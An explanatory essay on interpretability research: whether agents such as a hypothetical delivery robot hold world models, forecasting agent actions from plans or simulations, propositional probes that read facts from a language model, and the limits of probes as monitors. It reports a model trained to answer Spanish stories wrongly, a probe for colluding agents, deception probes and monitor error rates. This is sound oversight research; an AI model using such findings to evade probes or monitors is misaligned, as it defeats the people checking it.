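Suppose a delivery robot takes mail from the mailroom to a laboratory every morning. The northern corridor between them is 20 metres long, and the southern route is 40. One morning, builders put a barrier halfway along the northern corridor, behind a bend, so the robot can't see it from either end. The robot drives 10 metres, meets the barrier, turns back and takes the southern route, travelling 60 metres in all.

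This detour reveals little about what the robot has learned. The robot might have a reusable map of the building that serves any errand. It might have a task-bound map that it uses only for the mail. Or it might have learned only responses to what its camera shows, such as turning round at an obstacle and taking the next opening. Any of these could produce the same 60-metre detour. Getting stuck would not show which it had learned either, since forced detours ruined the taxi networks' routes even though probes could find the taxi's location in the networks.

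Later trips are more informative. Suppose the barrier stays up, the robot keeps its memory overnight, and its new errand is to take toner from a print room 5 metres before the mailroom to a workshop 5 metres beyond the laboratory.

| What the robot has | Next mail delivery | First toner delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable map | 40 m | 50 m |
| Task-bound map | 40 m | 70 m |
| Only learned responses | 60 m | 70 m |

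With a reusable map, the robot avoids the barrier on both errands. With a task-bound map, it avoids the barrier when carrying mail but drives up to it when carrying toner. With only learned responses, it drives up to the barrier every time.

A robot could also pass both tests by remembering a single instruction, "go south", without any map. To rule this out, a researcher would have to move the barrier around the building and vary the errands until it became implausible that the robot was using a separate rule for each case.

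A person with a floor plan can predict the robot's route to a place it has never visited if the robot has a reusable map. If it has only learned responses, its past behaviour helps predict only what it will do in similar scenes.

### Forecasts from plans and from simulations

To predict an agent's next moves, a researcher can look inside it or run a copy of it in a simulator. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared the two methods on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. They trained four kinds of agent:

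- MuZero has a learned world model and searches it with a procedure that its designers wrote.
- Thinker also has a learned world model, but learns for itself how to use it.
- DRC has no world model. It is the design in which Bush and colleagues later decoded plans.
- IMPALA is an ordinary model-free agent that shows no sign of planning.

For each agent, they trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the next five moves, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five were right. They also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and had predictors forecast whether the agent would step on it within five moves. Every predictor received the current board and move, and some also received the agent's internal state, which was the line of play its search had visited most often for MuZero and a set of activations for DRC and IMPALA.

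With 50,000 training examples, access to MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of five-move forecasts from 40% to 87%. If errors on the five moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans helped about as much. The activations of DRC and IMPALA improved move forecasts only moderately. They did not help with the blue square, probably because an agent has no reason to track paint that doesn't affect its reward.

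Chung and colleagues could not tell whether these activations helped because they contained plans or because they described the board in a more convenient form. The second explanation seems likely for IMPALA, which is not thought to have plans. For DRC, the later probes suggest that the activations did contain plans, and a predictor that had to learn their format may have missed part of them.

Simulation worked better for these two agents. Alongside each one, Chung and colleagues trained a world model that the agent never used. They then let the agent play five moves inside this model and gave the results to the predictor. The forecasts of both the moves and the blue square were better than those based on MuZero's and Thinker's plans. This method doesn't require a theory of what the agent represents, so it would work even for a robot with only learned responses. But the simulator has to produce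 the agent's raw inputs, which is much harder for a camera on a street than for a Sokoban board.

The simulator also has to be accurate. Chung and colleagues made the learned models worse by either shrinking the model, making a random quarter of the agent's moves fail, or displaying the agent up to one square away from its true position. In one example, the shrunken model let the agent push a box through a wall and lost the blue square. Move forecasts generally lost less accuracy when they relied on MuZero's and Thinker's plans than on simulation. A search can find a sensible move without predicting the board exactly, whereas an agent in a distorted simulation faces boards unlike any in its training and may behave differently. Neither method was consistently more robust for forecasts about the blue square. These tests used one agent of each kind and a single game, so the ranking is tentative.

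A robot's plan can be a better guide to its route than a simulation. In the delivery robot example, if nobody has added the barrier to the simulated building, the simulated robot may drive along the northern corridor, but the real robot's plan, if someone can read it, already includes the southern route.

### Reading facts from a language model

An inspector may want to know what an agent takes to be true as well as what it will do. If the agent has an implicit world model, the inspector can look for this information there, and it may be more reliable than the agent's own answers. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) tested this on Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions.

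Each text describes two people and gives a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each. The aim is to recover all six facts from the activations. Linear probes first identify the relevant words. The probe for occupations, for example, has one direction in the activations for each of 14 occupations. It returns the occupation whose direction best matches a word's activations, or none if every match is weak.

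These probes might find "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist", but not who has which job. Earlier work had found that activations also contain *binding* information, which is similar for words that belong together. To locate it, Feng and colleagues changed the activations for two names and two countries so that the model could no longer tell who lived where. They then looked for pairs of changes that restored the connection. Let *F*(*x*, *y*) be the model's average probability of a correct answer after they shift the activations for the names by *x* and those for the countries by *y*, in opposite directions for the two people. The second derivatives

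*H* = ∂²*F*/∂*x*∂*y*

show which changes to a name and a country work together. The 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough. When the researchers exchanged this part of the activations between two names, the model answered as if the two people had exchanged countries. The complete method gives each country, food and occupation to the name with the most similar binding information.

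The table compares this method with asking the model directly. Each cell gives the share of texts with all six facts right, followed by an overlap score. The overlap score is the number of facts in both the true and recovered lists divided by the number in either. If five of six recovered facts are right, the overlap is 5/7, or 0.71.

| Text | Asking the model | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple templates | 100%, 1.00 | 97%, 0.99 |
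| Short stories | 93%, 0.98 | 55%, 0.90 |
| Stories in Spanish | 40%, 0.78 | 26%, 0.78 |
| Short stories after "Always answer the opposite" | 4%, 0.48 | 55%, 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer them wrongly | 0%, 0.00 | 9%, 0.68 |

On ordinary texts, the probes never did better than asking the model. They were useful when something made the model answer wrongly. The instruction to answer the opposite is a fairly mild test, because anyone who reads the prompt can see it. The last row is more worrying, because a user could not tell from a Spanish story that somebody had tampered with the model.

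The probes read activations at the words of the story, and this kind of model computes those activations before it reaches the question. The results therefore suggest that the model had mostly understood the story and made its errors when answering. Feng and colleagues also described people in occupations that went against gender stereotypes. The probes were much less biased than the model's answers, but still somewhat biased, so stereotypes seem to affect how the model connects the facts as well as how it later uses them.

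Later work partly supports this account. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) repeats the gender comparison and reports that a different way of reading the binding information is more reliable than the one based on second derivatives. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines answers that depart from a document on a subject such as health or social bias. In 30 cases with Gemma 3, removing one direction from the activations raised the number of faithful answers from 18 to 28. This suggests the network still had the document's content when it answered unfaithfully. However, the study selected those cases by hand and presents the result only as proof that such a correction is possible.

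### What probes miss

Feng and colleagues' probes cover 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations, so if a story mentioned that Greg had a gun, they would not detect it. Likewise, a probe for barriers in the delivery robot would not reveal that the robot had mistaken a sleeping dog for a parcel. Sometimes the network may not contain the fact at all, as with the blue square.

The stories also describe people whose circumstances never change, whereas *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) uses texts in which objects move between boxes. It finds that models such as Llama-3.1-70B do not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes in the activations at the end of the text. An inspector therefore can't rely on finding a complete, current inventory there, even if the model can answer questions about individual boxes.

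That study also warns that a probe's high accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 21 different objects are divided equally among seven boxes. For any one box, a probe that always answers "not present" is correct for 18 of the 21 objects (86%).

Probes may also fail in conditions unlike those in their training. Feng and colleagues' method recovered all six facts from nearly every template but only about half of the stories. A small study on the forum LessWrong, *what happens when a collusion probe only finds a thin signal*, trained a probe to detect agents instructed to collude. The probe scored 0.60 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and only 0.55 to 0.60 in new scenarios. Earlier probes for deception in a larger model had scored at least 0.96, so success with one model and kind of misconduct is a poor predictor of success with another.

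A probe can detect information that has no effect on a model's behaviour. *It's How You Ask* (2026) looked at requests to a small Llama model that ended with a man's or a woman's name. A probe could identify the gender of the name with up to 72% accuracy, but the model's answers changed with the writing style of the request, not with the name. Someone who relied on the probe alone would have suspected the wrong cause of bias.

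### Why a correct state does not guarantee the right action

Suppose a probe correctly shows that the delivery robot has recorded the barrier. The robot may still go north. Its steering might rely on the camera, which shows a clear corridor as far as the bend, or training might have given it a strong preference for the short route. If *m* is the decoded state and *u* is everything else that influences the choice, then

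action = *π*(*m*, *u*),

where *π* is the robot's way of choosing. The decoded state determines the action only if *u* makes no difference, in which case the model is causally complete in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense. The chess network that found the right sacrifice and then played a quiet move is a real example of *u* making a difference.

A decoded state can still help an inspector check an action that the agent has proposed, as Balogh and Jelasity's chess results suggest. When they attacked the decoded board of their network trained on human games, 81% of the network's illegal moves were also illegal on that board. A program that compared each proposed move with that board could have rejected those moves, though it could not have predicted them from the board alone. Its usefulness would also depend on how many legal moves it rejected by mistake. Molinari and colleagues' untested proposal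 for vetoing a robot's actions is more ambitious, because it would rely on a decoded prediction of what each action will do.

### Labels chosen in advance

A designed model makes some of this easier. If engineers give the delivery robot a map with an entry for whether each corridor is open, an inspector can read the entry without training a probe or guessing which concepts the robot represents. Engineers can also make the model track things that the reward doesn't depend on. Chung and colleagues did this with the world models in their study by penalising errors in the predicted board, which encouraged the models to represent the blue square.

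A variable's label describes what engineers intended it to represent, but the controller may act on something else. If the route planner receives only the map, a change to the map must affect the route. If the controller also receives the camera image, as a network trained end to end usually does, it can learn to ignore the map. MuZero's plans predicted its moves so well because its search chooses those moves.

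Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks show that a network's model of the board can become accurate without gaining much control over its moves. Training a network to output the board as well as the next move hardly made its play from ordinary openings more reliable. Yet for the network trained on human games, it raised from 81% to 98% the share of illegal moves that the decoded board would have ruled out. The extra training may have helped more in unfamiliar positions. After 60 random moves, the network with board training made an illegal move in 34% of games against a random opponent, compared with 50% for the network without it. Under the strongest attack, the figures were 80% and 86%. There was only one network of each kind, so some of the difference may be chance.

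They also measured which small changes to the last layer's activations would most affect each output. The changes that most affected the board output were almost perpendicular to those that most affected the move output, and they concluded that the two outputs work independently. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions among 768 units would also be nearly perpendicular. The measurement, like their probes, covers only the last layer.

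Labels can have a larger effect in other settings. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reports that giving language models the state of the world during training improved both their tracking of that state and the text they wrote. Researchers could then read the state by prompting the model, without a probe. They therefore have to test whether a labelled model drives behaviour in each system, just as they do for an implicit one.

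### What an inspector should demand

The evidence an inspector needs depends on how they will use the decoded model. For forecasts in familiar conditions, a reliable correlation may be enough. Anyone who wants to correct the robot by editing its map, or to rely on the map when conditions change, also needs to know that the robot uses it. Bush and colleagues' procedure for Sokoban is a good starting point, because it compares probes with the raw input, examines how plans form, and then edits them. For the delivery robot, an inspector should ask for the following:

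- The probe for barriers should do clearly better on the robot's activations than the same kind of probe does on the camera image or on an untrained network. It should also beat always answering "no barrier".
- It should work in buildings that were absent from its training data. Holding back random pictures from the same building is a much easier test.
- Adding a barrier to the robot's internal record should change its route on every errand that the map supposedly serves, while random edits of the same size should not.
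- When researchers hold the record fixed and change the camera image, the route should stay the same. If it changes, the robot is also getting information another way, and the inspector has to monitor that too.
- The developers should repeat these tests after any further training. In the Spanish stories, training the language model to answer wrongly also reduced the share of texts that the probes got completely right, from 26% to 9%.

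The inspector also needs error rates for the rare cases that matter. Chung and colleagues warn that a false alarm could lead people to shut down an agent that wasn't about to do anything wrong. Suppose the robot is about to do something dangerous on one trip in 1,000, and a monitor detects 95% of dangerous trips but also raises an alarm on 5% of safe ones. In 1,000 trips, it will raise an average of about 50 false alarms and slightly less than one correct alarm. That many false alarms may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the robot stop and ask for help, but not if each one shuts down all deliveries for the day.
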